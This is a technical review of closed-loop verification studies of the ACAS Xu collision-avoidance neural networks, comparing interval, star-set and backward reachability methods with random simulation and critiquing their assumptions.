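Suppose the intruder's possible positions form a line from a point 300 ft to the right and 600 ft ahead of the ownship to a point 600 ft to the right and 300 ft ahead. Every point on this line is at least 636 ft from the ownship. But the smallest box around the line has a corner 300 ft to the right and 300 ft ahead, only 424 ft from the ownship, so the box overlaps the NMAC region.

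Motion within each second causes the same problem. If the two aircraft fly at right angles to each other at 700 and 600 ft/s, the intruder moves diagonally relative to the ownship, and a single box for the whole second has to be at least 700 ft by 600 ft. Clavière and colleagues divide each second into ten intervals and use a separate box for each, which can be as small as 70 ft by 60 ft. Together, the ten boxes follow the diagonal much more closely.

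Merging can also introduce larger errors. For example, two branches may both have strong left as their current advisory. In one, the ownship has been turning left for some time and the intruder will pass 600 ft to its right. In the other, the ownship turned right first and has only just reversed, and the intruder will pass 600 ft to its left. Neither branch contains an NMAC, but the smallest box around both does, because it extends from 600 ft on one side of the ownship to 600 ft on the other.

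Keeping more than five boxes would reduce this effect but require more computing. Starting from smaller boxes also helps, because fewer advisories are possible in each one and there is less to merge.

### The encounters

The intruder starts on a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship, the assumed range of the sensors, with any heading that points into the circle. It flies straight at 600 ft/s. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and starts with the advisory "clear of conflict". The ownship is the faster aircraft, as in the HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu proofs, so an intruder behind it cannot catch up while the ownship flies straight.

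Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, which gives 198,764 starting cells. The software analysed each one for up to 20 seconds of flight. If it could not certify a cell, it halved the ranges of both position coordinates and the heading, producing eight smaller cells, and tried again. It split cells at most twice, so one starting cell could become 64 pieces.

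The certified share counts each piece by its size:

certified share = (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64) / 198,764

where n₀ is the number of cells certified whole, n₁ the number of pieces certified after one split, and n₂ the number certified after two. If six of a cell's eight pieces pass, and the other two split into 16 smaller pieces of which ten pass, the cell counts as 6/8 + 10/64, or about 0.91.

The slides for *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* raise a question about the motion model. They give the equations as

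x′ = −v_int · sin ψ

y′ = v_int · cos ψ − v_own

ψ′ = −u

where x is the intruder's distance to the right of the ownship, y its distance ahead, ψ its relative heading and u the ownship's turn rate to the left. Because these axes turn with the ownship, the first equation also needs a term + u·y and the second a term − u·x. Suppose the ownship turns hard left for one second while an intruder approaches from 8,000 ft dead ahead. The intruder should end up about 370 ft to the right of the ownship's nose, mainly because the nose has swung 3 degrees to the left. The equations on the slides put it 16 ft to the left. The slides may simply abbreviate the model, but if the analysis used these equations, its certificates would not apply to real aircraft motion. The interpretation below assumes that the analysis included the missing terms.

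### The map of certified starts

The analysis took about 12 days on a computer with two 12-core processors, and it certified 90.3% of the starting states. The certified share was about 75% where the intruder came from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. These two directions also took the most computing time, about 14 hours for each 500 ft of the circle, compared with about 17 minutes or less elsewhere.

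The remaining 9.7% was not proved safe. Clavière and colleagues did not run simulations from these cells to check whether any led to a real NMAC, and they list a search for unsafe trajectories as future work. Some of the cells could be unsafe, since Bak and Tran later found real NMACs with the same networks, although their model leaves out the one-second delay.

The table below compares the 90.3% with what would happen if neither aircraft ever turned. Its last three rows are rough estimates from straight-flight geometry, with starting positions and headings spread evenly as in the cells. The rows overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.

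| Starting states | Share |
|---|---|
| Certified safe with the networks | 90.3% |
| Not proved safe with the networks | 9.7% |
| NMAC if neither aircraft turns (estimate) | 3% |
| Aircraft moving apart from the start (estimate) | 31% |
| Intruder still within 8,000 ft after 20 seconds if neither aircraft turns (estimate) | 12% |

An ownship that ignored every advisory would therefore avoid an NMAC from about 97% of these starts, more than the 90.3% the analysis could certify for the networks. The 97% describes what would actually happen and the 90.3% only what the analysis could prove, so the comparison does not show that the networks are worse than no system. It does show that most of the certified starts would have avoided an NMAC without any advisories. Clavière and colleagues do not report how many of the other starts, about 3% of the total, were certified, and that share would better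 measure the protection the networks provide.

The uncertified starts make up 9.7% of the total. By the same estimate, at most 3% of all starts would end in an NMAC in straight flight, so in at least two thirds of the uncertified starts the aircraft would pass safely if the ownship did nothing. In these cases, either the encounter is safe but the analysis failed to prove it, or the networks steer the ownship into an NMAC that it would have avoided by flying straight. Simulations started inside the uncertified cells could find examples of the latter.

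Some cells may have failed only because the analysis stopped too soon. The published algorithm certifies a start only if the intruder leaves the 8,000 ft circle within 20 seconds. If the intruder starts directly to the right of the ownship, on a heading that converges with the ownship's at 30 degrees, and neither aircraft turns, they are only about 4,100 ft apart after 20 seconds, near their closest point. The algorithm could not certify this start, however accurate its boxes were. In straight flight, the intruder would still be inside the circle after 20 seconds for about 12% of starts, more than the 9.7% that went uncertified. Turns must therefore have taken the intruder out of the circle in time in many of these encounters, unless the experiment did not enforce the 20-second limit.

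Clavière and colleagues suggest that encounters are most critical when the intruder comes from the front left or right rather than from straight ahead. The slides mention only the left, but the paper describes the results as roughly symmetrical. The researchers add that developers could use this information to generate new data and retrain the networks. The map does not justify calling these encounters the most critical, because it shows only where a proof is difficult. A proof would be difficult there for several reasons even if the networks performed well.

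An intruder on a collision course from 45 degrees to one side takes about 9.6 seconds to arrive, compared with 6.2 seconds from straight ahead, so the boxes have longer to grow. The ownship can pass in front of this intruder or behind it, and if a box allows both choices, the analysis may later merge them. The starting boxes are also less precise at this angle. A short arc straight ahead is nearly flat, so its box is very thin, but an 80 ft arc at 45 degrees runs along the diagonal of a box about 57 ft on each side. The two empty corners of that box are about 40 ft from any real starting position.

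Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later claimed that star sets, which are more flexible than boxes, close the gap in these regions. If they are right, much of that gap came from the method rather than the networks.

### Head-on encounters with too little time to turn

Some of the uncertified cells probably do contain real NMACs that no advisory could prevent. Suppose the intruder starts 8,000 ft dead ahead and flies straight at the ownship. The aircraft close at 1,300 ft/s, so they meet after about 6.2 seconds. The first advisory takes effect after one second, which leaves just over five seconds to turn. As a rough estimate, a turn moves the ownship sideways by

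½ · speed · turn rate · time² = ½ · 700 · 0.052 · 5.15² ≈ 490 ft

with the turn rate of 3 degrees per second converted to radians. Even an immediate strong turn in the best direction therefore falls just short of the 500 ft needed. Without the one-second delay, the same formula gives about 690 ft, and the ownship would escape.

By similar arithmetic, an NMAC is unavoidable only if the intruder starts within about 9 degrees of straight ahead and is almost exactly on a collision course. Roughly a hundred of the 198,764 starting cells meet both conditions, so unavoidable NMACs account for very little of the uncertified 9.7%. They do not explain the low share at the front left and right, because if an intruder approaches on a collision course from 45 degrees to one side, a strong turn away from it keeps the aircraft about 1,100 ft apart.

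The starting conditions also make the head-on case look slightly better than it would be in flight. In the analysis, the network receives its first inputs at the moment the intruder crosses the 8,000 ft circle. A real intruder could cross just after the controller has taken its inputs. The next inputs would come almost a second later, when the intruder might be only 6,700 ft away. The ownship would then have about four seconds to turn and would move only about 320 ft sideways. The certificates do not cover encounters where the network receives its first inputs after the intruder has crossed the circle, including many from other directions that may well be safe.

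Longer-range sensors would help in both situations. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 ft, and at the same closing speed an intruder detected there would take more than 45 seconds to arrive. But the ownship might then start turning before the intruder came within 8,000 ft. The certificates assume that the advisory at that distance is still clear of conflict, so they would not apply to an ownship that was already turning.

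### Switching to another controller

Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could use the map in flight. When the ownship first detects an intruder, a monitor would look up the starting state and switch to a more robust controller if the networks had no certificate for it. The lookup would be simple because it requires only the intruder's position and heading.

The other controller would need its own evidence of safety in those starts, and no controller could resolve the head-on cases described above. The map also covers only one pair of speeds. ACAS sXu's table has 72 speed pairs, and at 12 days each, mapping that many would take more than two years on the same computer. The certificates would still hold only at those exact speeds. Analyzing ranges of speeds instead would make the boxes larger and probably leave more starts uncertified.

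Clavière's doctoral research also included a method for comparing the networks directly with the controller they approximate, and a hybrid controller that combines the two to save memory while remaining safe, according to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023). Like the safety net for HorizontalCAS, this approach relies on the original controller being safe, whereas the map of starting states tests directly whether the aircraft can come too close.

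The reachability software later became SAMBA. *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other tools on 225 problems, drawn from ACAS Xu, from a system that commands climbs and descents, and from a cart balancing a pole. At least one tool solved 97.3% of the problems. SAMBA's enclosures were less precise than those of NNV, which uses star sets, and SAMBA relied on shortcuts to compensate. Precision can save time, because a tighter enclosure allows fewer advisories and so creates fewer branches. This made NNV perform better on the climb-and-descent system.

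## Star-set reachability on ten encounter geometries

The interval method left cells undecided partly because an upright box is a poor fit for a slanted set of positions, whereas a star set can slant. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied star sets to the same five networks in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* in January 2021, and a journal version followed in 2023. They defined ten encounters and certified all ten with two tools, NNV and nnenum.

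### Sets that slant

A star set has a centre c, a few basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints.

The slanted line of intruder positions that could not be certified with a box runs from 300 ft right and 600 ft ahead of the ownship to 600 ft right and 300 ft ahead. A star set can represent a narrow strip around this line, with centre (450, 450), basis vectors (150, −150) and (10, 10), and both coefficients between −1 and 1. The strip's nearest point to the ownship is (440, 440), 622 ft away, whereas the smallest upright box around the strip has a corner 410 ft away.

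If the intruder then drops back 100 ft relative to the ownship, only the centre changes, to (450, 350). If the axes rotate, the software rotates the centre and the basis vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. Neither step adds unreachable states to the set.

Cutting a star set is also exact. Suppose the network advises strong left when the intruder is more than 450 ft to the right, and weak left otherwise. In the strip, the strong-left condition is 150α₁ + 10α₂ > 0. Adding this constraint to the star set gives the strong-left part, and adding 150α₁ + 10α₂ ≤ 0 gives the weak-left part.

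The same operations carry a star set through a neural network, because a neuron's weighted sum is a linear operation. If the sum can be positive or negative within the set, the software cuts the set where the sum is zero, and the neuron is linear on each side. With 300 neurons per network, the number of cuts could grow quickly. The nnenum tool therefore starts with a faster over-approximation and makes exact cuts only if more than one advisory seems possible.

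### Pairing each advisory with its states

Switching between networks can also make the number of sets grow rapidly. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate this with an encounter in which every set allows two advisories at every step.

If the software keeps one list of sets and a separate list of advisories, it has to combine every set with every advisory. The third step combines two sets with all five advisories, which makes 10 new sets. The number then grows fivefold at each step and reaches 781,250 at the tenth. Most of these combinations are impossible because the network never gives that advisory in that set.

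They solved this by recording which set produced each advisory. The number of sets then only doubles at each step, reaching 512 at the tenth. The result is also more precise, because the impossible combinations no longer add unreachable states.

Even doubling at each step would produce too many sets over a whole encounter. Most of the ten encounters take about 100 seconds, or 50 steps, to reach the point of collision, and 49 doublings would give more than 500 trillion sets. In practice the growth slows because each cut makes the pieces smaller, and a smaller piece is less likely to contain a boundary between two advisories.

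### The encounters

The ownship can start anywhere in a rectangle that extends 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and 200 ft ahead and behind. The intruder's starting position and both aircraft's speeds and starting headings are single values. The aircraft are at the same altitude, the intruder flies straight, and the networks issue an advisory every two seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose this interval because very frequent advisories could make the ownship switch back and forth between turns, while infrequent ones could come too late.

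"Abeam" means the intruder starts directly to one side. "Gaining" means it comes from behind and to one side, and "closing" means it starts ahead and to one side. The last column is a geometric estimate of how much of the starting rectangle would lead to an NMAC if both aircraft flew straight.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) | NMAC if neither turns |
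|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 | 100% |
| Right abeam | 609 | 750 | 43,736 | 100% |
| Left gaining | 205 | 600 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Right gaining | 100 | 200 | 43,736 | almost none |
| Left closing | 362 | 300 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Right closing | 636 | 450 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Right isosceles | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 | 26% |
| Intruder tail chase | 463 | 900 | 43,736 | 10% |
| Ownship tail chase | 497 | 60 | 43,736 | 10% |
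| Head-on | 600 | 600 | 120,000 | 10% |

The last column shows the share of starts that would end in an NMAC in straight flight. In the abeam encounters, every start would, because the intruder approaches exactly sideways relative to the ownship, and shifting the start sideways changes when the aircraft meet but not whether they do. The certificates prove that the networks prevent all of these NMACs. The share averages about 30% across the ten encounters, compared with about 3% in the interval study.

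Unlike the others, the right gaining encounter does not put the aircraft on a collision course at its listed speeds and headings. From the nominal start, they would pass about 4,500 ft apart. They would collide if the ownship flew at 116 ft/s instead of 100. As listed, the encounter tests whether the networks cause an NMAC but hardly tests whether they can prevent one.

The intruder is faster than the ownship in five of the ten encounters. The ownship was always faster in the HorizontalCAS, ACAS sXu and interval proofs, so these certificates cover a kind of encounter that the earlier proofs did not.

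The ten geometries leave out most crossing traffic. Apart from the head-on case, the two headings never differ by more than about 45 degrees. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues justify this by the American rule that assigns eastbound and westbound aircraft different cruising altitudes. The rule makes crossing encounters less common, but a collision avoidance system is meant for cases where other safeguards fail.

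The networks also have plenty of time to act. From the nominal starts, the aircraft would take about 100 seconds to meet in eight of the encounters and more than seven minutes in the left closing one. In the head-on encounter, the ownship first turns after flying about 30,000 ft, when the intruder is about 60,000 ft away, just inside the 60,760 ft limit of the networks' training data. Nearly 50 seconds then remain before the aircraft would meet, and weak right turns are enough to avoid a collision.

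The ownship usually turns away from the side the intruder is coming from. When it catches up with a slower intruder, it tends to turn right, even from starts up to about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's track, where a right turn takes it across that track. Both tools certified these starts too, although a left turn would seem more natural there.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not claim that the ten encounters provide full coverage. A certificate for an intruder at 900 ft/s does not cover one at 901 ft/s. Bak and Tran, two members of the team, later found collisions elsewhere in the operating range.

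### 39 hours and three minutes

In the 2021 version, only nnenum handled the full starting rectangle. NNV used a square extending 100 ft in each direction, with a hundredth of the rectangle's area. It also started each encounter late, shortly before the ownship's first turn. In the intruder tail chase, NNV could vary the starting position only sideways, because when both directions were uncertain, the sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory.

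For the journal version, NNV covered the full rectangle by dividing it into smaller pieces in advance. It took an average of 140,819 seconds (about 39 hours) per encounter, while nnenum took 172 seconds. That makes nnenum about 800 times faster, or close to three orders of magnitude, although Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the difference as about four.

NNV divides the starting set before the analysis begins, while nnenum divides a set only when it allows several advisories. To compute the motion, NNV uses CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, to enclose the solutions of nine nonlinear equations, including equations for the distance and the two angles. nnenum tracks only the positions and headings of the two aircraft and calculates the network inputs from them.

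Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also converted the computing times into numbers of simulations. In the time nnenum needs for one encounter, a computer could run about 520,000 simulations, or 0.13 for every square foot of the rectangle. If their starting points were spread over a grid, they would be less than 3 ft apart. In the time NNV needs, the computer could run 114 simulations per square foot.

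A grid that fine would miss only a very small or thin dangerous region, so for these encounters the proof adds little practical confidence over simulation. A proof should add more when speeds and headings vary too, because covering five variables with a similarly fine grid would take far too many simulations. Neither tool has analysed such a starting set in these encounters.

### Two encounters where the tools disagree

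To compare the tools, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from random starts in each encounter and measured how far apart the two tools placed the ownship. In seven encounters the difference was less than a millionth of a foot, and in the left abeam encounter it was less than a foot. The other two were very different:

| Encounter | Average sideways difference | Largest sideways difference |
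|---|---|---|
| Intruder tail chase | 243 ft | about 1,100 ft |
| Head-on | 72 ft | 271 ft |

In the head-on encounter, NNV gave some weak right advisories at a step where nnenum gave only clear of conflict. In the intruder tail chase, the two tools' advisories differed at the fifth step, and the ownship ended up on different paths.

Over-approximation cannot explain this, because the individual simulations also disagree. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the tools use different equation solvers or slightly different motion models. That could explain a tiny initial difference, but not why it grows to hundreds of feet in these two encounters and stays negligible in the others.

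A likely reason is that a tiny rounding difference can flip an angle between 180° and −180°. These values are at opposite ends of the networks' input range, so the flip can change the advisory. In the intruder tail chase, the intruder's bearing is 180° at the nominal start. In the head-on encounter, the relative heading is 180° at every start. None of the other eight encounters starts with either angle near 180°. In the ownship tail chase, where both angles are zero, the tools agree almost perfectly. Bak and Tran considered the same jump between 180° and −180° a strong candidate for the cause of one collision they found with the compressed networks.

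Each tool therefore certified a slightly different controller in these two encounters. Both versions were safe, but an aircraft's computer would do its own rounding and might follow a third path. To cover every implementation, the analysis would have to allow the advisories for both 180° and −180° whenever an angle is within rounding error of ±180°.

### The motion model and the two-second checks

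nnenum's certificates also depend on an approximation. The tool simulates the motion numerically within each set and uses the result to build a linear model of the distance and angles that the networks receive. Reachability through a linear model is fast, but a linear model of a curved function has an error, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe no step that bounds this error and adds it to the set.

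The error comes from converting positions into distances and bearings, not from the ownship's movement. The ownship's speed and heading are known exactly, so all starts that receive the same advisories move by the same amount, and the set of positions keeps its shape. In a tail chase, moving the ownship 5,000 ft sideways at a distance of 43,736 ft increases the distance by about 285 ft, which a linear model built at the centre of the set would miss completely. For a set that extends only 100 ft to each side, the error is about 0.1 ft.

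nnenum's repeated cutting makes the sets small, and its computed sets look very similar to the simulations. A large error is therefore unlikely. But a small one could still put a thin strip of states on the wrong side of a boundary between two advisories, and the analysis would then follow the wrong path for those states. Without an error bound, nnenum's result is strong numerical evidence rather than a strict proof. NNV over-approximates both the motion and the networks' outputs, so its slower certificates provide the stronger guarantee.

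Both tools may leave the distance between the aircraft unchecked between control steps. NNV's published algorithm tests the distance on the set it passes to the next step, so it apparently does so only once every two seconds. nnenum also works from one control step to the next. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft get 2,400 ft closer in two seconds, more than twice the width of the NMAC region.

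If the aircraft are far enough apart at each check, no NMAC can occur between checks. About 1,300 ft is enough in the head-on encounter, and about 2,400 ft in all ten, even if the aircraft approach each other at the sum of their speeds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the ownship stayed much farther away than the required 500 ft, but they do not give the minimum separation.

The separation was probably large enough in most cases. In the head-on encounter, for example, a weak turn held for ten seconds and followed by straight flight would put the ownship about 7,000 ft to the side by the time the aircraft passed each other. NNV can determine this because it also computes the sets between control steps, at intervals of 0.05 seconds in the 2021 version.

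### The comparison with the interval method

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their results as an improvement on the interval study by Clavière and colleagues. They write that the interval method could verify only 75% of the area in the seven encounters where the intruder comes from the side, while star sets verified all of it.

The interval study did not analyse those seven encounters. Its 75% refers to intruders that start 8,000 ft away at the front left or front right. The intruder starts in one of those directions in only three of the seven encounters (left closing, right closing and right isosceles), and it is at least five times as far away. It starts directly to the side in two of the others and behind in the remaining two.

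The conditions differ in other ways too:

| | Interval study | Star-set study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 8,000 ft | 43,736 to 120,000 ft |
| Speeds (ownship, intruder) | 700 and 600 ft/s | ten different pairs |
| Intruder headings | all that enter the circle | one per encounter |
| Time between advisories | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Delay before an advisory takes effect | 1 second | none |
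| Distance check | throughout each second | apparently every 2 seconds |

Most of these differences make the star-set problems easier. A start at 8,000 ft leaves little time to turn, so some of the interval study's uncertified starts may be unsafe, and no method could correctly certify those. The fixed headings also help, because if the intruder's heading could vary by 0.01 radians, as it does within each cell of the interval study, its position would spread by about 1,000 ft over 100 seconds at 1,000 ft/s.

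In other respects the star-set problems are harder, because the starting rectangles are much larger than the 80 ft arcs and the analysis has to follow the aircraft for longer. Star sets are also tighter than boxes in principle, and the later comparison of SAMBA with NNV confirmed this on shared problems. So star sets would probably certify more than 75% of the front-left and front-right starts. The ten encounters do not show how much more, but running nnenum from the 8,000 ft circle with the same speeds and delay would.

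### Forward reachability since 2023

No newer closed-loop forward-reachability result on the 45 networks appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. Researchers still use the networks, but mostly for open-loop tests. CORA, for example, can analyse both open and closed loops, but its developers entered it in the open-loop ACAS Xu category of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

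A closed-loop result would most naturally appear in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition whose neural network category covers controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks, the same ones as in 2025. The only one about collision avoidance is VerticalCAS, a climb-and-descent system whose nine networks each have five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

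In that benchmark, the intruder starts about 130 ft below a descending ownship, and the competitors test four rates of descent. CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, obtained the same results. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration that an advisory permits, the two slower descents are safe over the ten steps tested and the two faster ones lead to an NMAC. With the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent is safe. Each case took less than half a second. These results concern much smaller networks and a different manoeuvre, so they are not evidence for or against the ten certificates.

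Switching between networks may be one reason the 45 are missing. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach, another competitor, supports several controllers in discrete time, so both teams had to write special code for VerticalCAS. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no benchmark network has more than a thousand neurons, and they would like larger ones in future.

Suitable problems for the 45 networks already exist. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed closed-loop properties for them under several sets of assumptions and supplied simulation code for the Dubins model and a more detailed model of an F-16. They tested the properties with random simulations, partly to find the ones closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and left the proofs to others. The 2026 competition did not include these properties.

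*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a logical proof to establish which actions keep the system safe indefinitely, then checks the network alone against that proof, which avoids computing the motion and the network together. Its aircraft case study covers climbs and descents. The latest version of NNV, described in *NNV3* (Johnson, 2026), adds star sets for video, graph-structured data and networks whose weights may vary. Its new benchmarks include malware detection, medical imaging and power grids.

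## Backward reachability and random simulation on the same networks

The star-set certificates cover ten encounters, each with fixed speeds and headings. In work presented at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2022, Bak and Tran tried to certify the networks for their entire operating range at once, but failed because they found real NMACs. They also ran 300 million random encounters on the same networks under the same assumptions, which makes their study the most direct comparison of reachability analysis and simulation on the 45 networks.

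### Starting from the collision

A forward analysis has to begin with every place where an intruder could appear, and most of those encounters are harmless. Bak and Tran begin with the NMACs and work back in time. Only relative positions matter to the networks, so they place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of the NMAC. The ownship can then be anywhere within 500 ft, with any heading and speed. They divide these states into cells, and their first grid used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees:

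4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 advisories × 2 = 1,267,200 cells

The five advisories are the commands that the ownship could have been following in the last second. The factor of 2 accounts for two cases, one in which the aircraft stay at the same altitude and one in which their altitudes converge and τ falls by one each second. On the same grid, even a single ring of starting positions at the edge of the networks' range would need about 24 million cells.

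For each cell, the software computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. This step is exact. The motion is linear while the turn rate is constant, provided that the model stores each velocity as east and north components instead of a speed and a heading. A linear step can be reversed, and the cells are star sets (Bak and Tran call them AH-polytopes), so moving them back adds no unreachable states. The only overapproximation comes at the beginning, where straight edges enclose a curved range of velocities, and on this grid it is about 0.1 ft/s.

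The result is a set of states from which a given advisory would lead to the NMAC. The software must then find where in that set the networks give that advisory.

### Rounding the state

Bak and Tran avoid analysing the inside of the networks by changing the controller slightly, so that it rounds the aircraft state to the centre of a grid cell before the network sees it. Running the network once at the centre then gives the advisory for every state in the cell. Jia and Rinard had proposed a similar idea in 2021 for checking single outputs, but they rounded the network's inputs. Rounding positions and velocities instead keeps the cells' edges straight, so the linear step can still handle them exactly. It also removes a difficulty that nnenum had with converting positions to distances and bearings, because the software now converts only single points.

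Suppose that at the NMAC the ownship is 300 ft north of the intruder and flying west at 200 ft/s, while the intruder flies east at 600 ft/s. Suppose also that the last advisory was clear of conflict. One second earlier, the intruder was 800 ft west and 300 ft south of the ownship, which the system rounds to 750 ft west and 250 ft south on the 500 ft grid. The software runs all five networks for τ = 0 on the rounded state, one for each possible previous advisory. If only N(1, 1) outputs clear of conflict, the previous advisory must also have been clear of conflict, and the software steps back another second. If none of the five networks outputs clear of conflict, the rounded system cannot reach this NMAC by this route, and the search drops the route.

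In practice the software moves whole sets. It checks each grid cell that a set touches. If all of them give the required advisory, it keeps the set in one piece. Otherwise it cuts the set along the cell boundaries and keeps only the pieces in cells that give that advisory.

A branch of the search ends when it reaches a state with no possible predecessor or a distance of more than 60,760 ft. Beyond that distance the system always commands clear of conflict, so such a state is a valid start, and the rounded system is unsafe. If every branch from every cell ends without exceeding that distance, the rounded system is certified safe. In theory a branch could also go on forever, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

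### Replaying and refining

A failure of the rounded system may be caused only by the rounding. To check, the software takes a starting state from the middle of the dangerous set and simulates the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If that run also ends in an NMAC, it is a counterexample for the original system. Otherwise, the software halves one of the three grid steps, taking them in turn, and repeats the search.

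Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either certifies a rounded system or finds a counterexample in the original one. The main case in the proof is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all lead to a collision. Because every step is reversible, the ball ends up as a region of NMAC states with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid will have a cell that fits inside it.

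They acknowledge that their completeness theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The procedure stops at the first grid that passes, and the original networks could still cause a collision that the rounding happens to remove.

### Collisions within a minute

On the full operating range, the search usually found counterexamples in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The first, coarse grid was enough because the starting states it produced also led to NMACs without rounding.

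Bak and Tran publish four traces in full. The last column below is a geometric calculation from their starting states.

| Encounter | Speeds of ownship and intruder (ft/s) | Ownship's turn | Final distance | If neither aircraft turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase | 114 and 1,100 | 88.5° right | 254 ft | they pass about 4,300 ft apart |
| Slow intruder | 111 and 390 | 129° left, then 48° right | 471 ft | NMAC at about 75 ft |
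| Turn at the edge of range | 140 and 1,113 | 102° right | 309 ft | NMAC at about 493 ft |
| Fast ownship, changing altitude | 964 and 1,198 | 115.5° right | 498.5 ft | they pass 36 seconds before altitudes meet |

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind at nearly ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship starts about 2,200 ft to the left of the intruder's track and is slowly moving away from it. When the intruder is 54,540 ft away, the networks command a weak right turn. After 12 seconds the ownship is flying parallel to the intruder's track, and if the turn ended there, the intruder would pass about 2,650 ft away. But the networks keep turning the ownship right for another 42 seconds, which brings it to within about 130 ft of the track just as the intruder arrives.

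The slow-intruder encounter lasts 159 seconds. The intruder comes from the front right on a collision course. The networks output clear of conflict until the intruder is 35,436 ft away, then weak left for 86 seconds. By the end of this turn, the ownship is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which is 4,852 ft behind it and more than three times as fast. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes from −179° to 179°, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. The ownship turns back across the intruder's track and has an NMAC 16 seconds later.

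The geometry supports Bak and Tran's suspicion that the jump in the bearing caused the collision, since continuing the weak left turn would have kept the aircraft about 700 ft apart. But the networks' earlier commands had already removed most of a large margin. If the networks had stopped the left turn after 31 seconds, the aircraft would have passed about 2,700 ft apart.

In the encounter at the edge of range, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Their trace supports the second suggestion more, because the ownship has over 50 seconds to act and turning right is a good choice at first. Stopping the turn after 18 seconds would have left about 1,200 ft between the aircraft.

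In all four traces, the ownship never flies straight again once it begins to turn. This fits the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues had observed in single outputs. Four published examples are too few to establish how common the pattern is, but they show that these particular collisions were avoidable with the advisories available. The fuzzing studies did not check this for each crash.

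### Proofs at restricted speeds

Many of the counterexamples had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to certify the networks for a faster ownship. They halved the position and speed steps and searched again.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | NMACs in the original system | usually under a minute |
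| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | rounded system certified safe | 3.7 million cells, 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | NMAC in the original system at 964.1 | further refinement |
| 200 | 185 | rounded system certified safe | 38,400 cells, 60.6 seconds |

The proof for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s covers a much wider range of encounters than any forward analysis of these networks has. It includes every bearing and heading, and intruders that are stationary, slower than the ownship or faster. But it covers less than a fifth of the ownship speeds the networks are meant to handle. Few unmanned aircraft would benefit from it, because 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises.

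Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not work. The search still found counterexamples with the original networks, including the one at 390 ft/s.

Just below 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was safe at equal altitude but not when the altitudes converged. In the counterexample at 964 ft/s, the intruder crosses from the left, and the aircraft lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, still at different altitudes, and be more than ten miles apart by the time their altitudes met. As in the tail chase, the system causes the collision, here by turning the ownship until it flies beside the intruder, which keeps the two aircraft close together.

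The collision is also very marginal. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation and are already moving apart, so they would leave the 500 ft circle about a hundredth of a second later. According to Bak and Tran, it seems the collision could have been avoided if the networks had not kept commanding right turns in the last few seconds.

The 60.6-second proof uses the same speeds as the HorizontalCAS proof, which took 227 processor-hours on smaller networks. If all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, the backward method used 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth as much. However, the HorizontalCAS proof covers networks that receive the exact state, while the backward proof covers a controller that rounds it.

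### 300 million random encounters

For the comparison with simulation, Bak and Tran kept the idealised assumptions of their proof. They drew the starting distance from 60,760 to 63,160 ft and the bearing, relative heading and both speeds uniformly from their full ranges. When the altitudes converged, they also drew the initial τ from 25 to 160 seconds. They ran batches of 1.5 million encounters to match the size of the developers' original test, and repeated each batch 100 times.

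| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 150 million | 150 million |
| NMACs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, random sampling | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an NMAC, random sampling | 927.6 ft/s | not reported |
| Slowest intruder in an NMAC, backward search | 390.1 ft/s | not reported |

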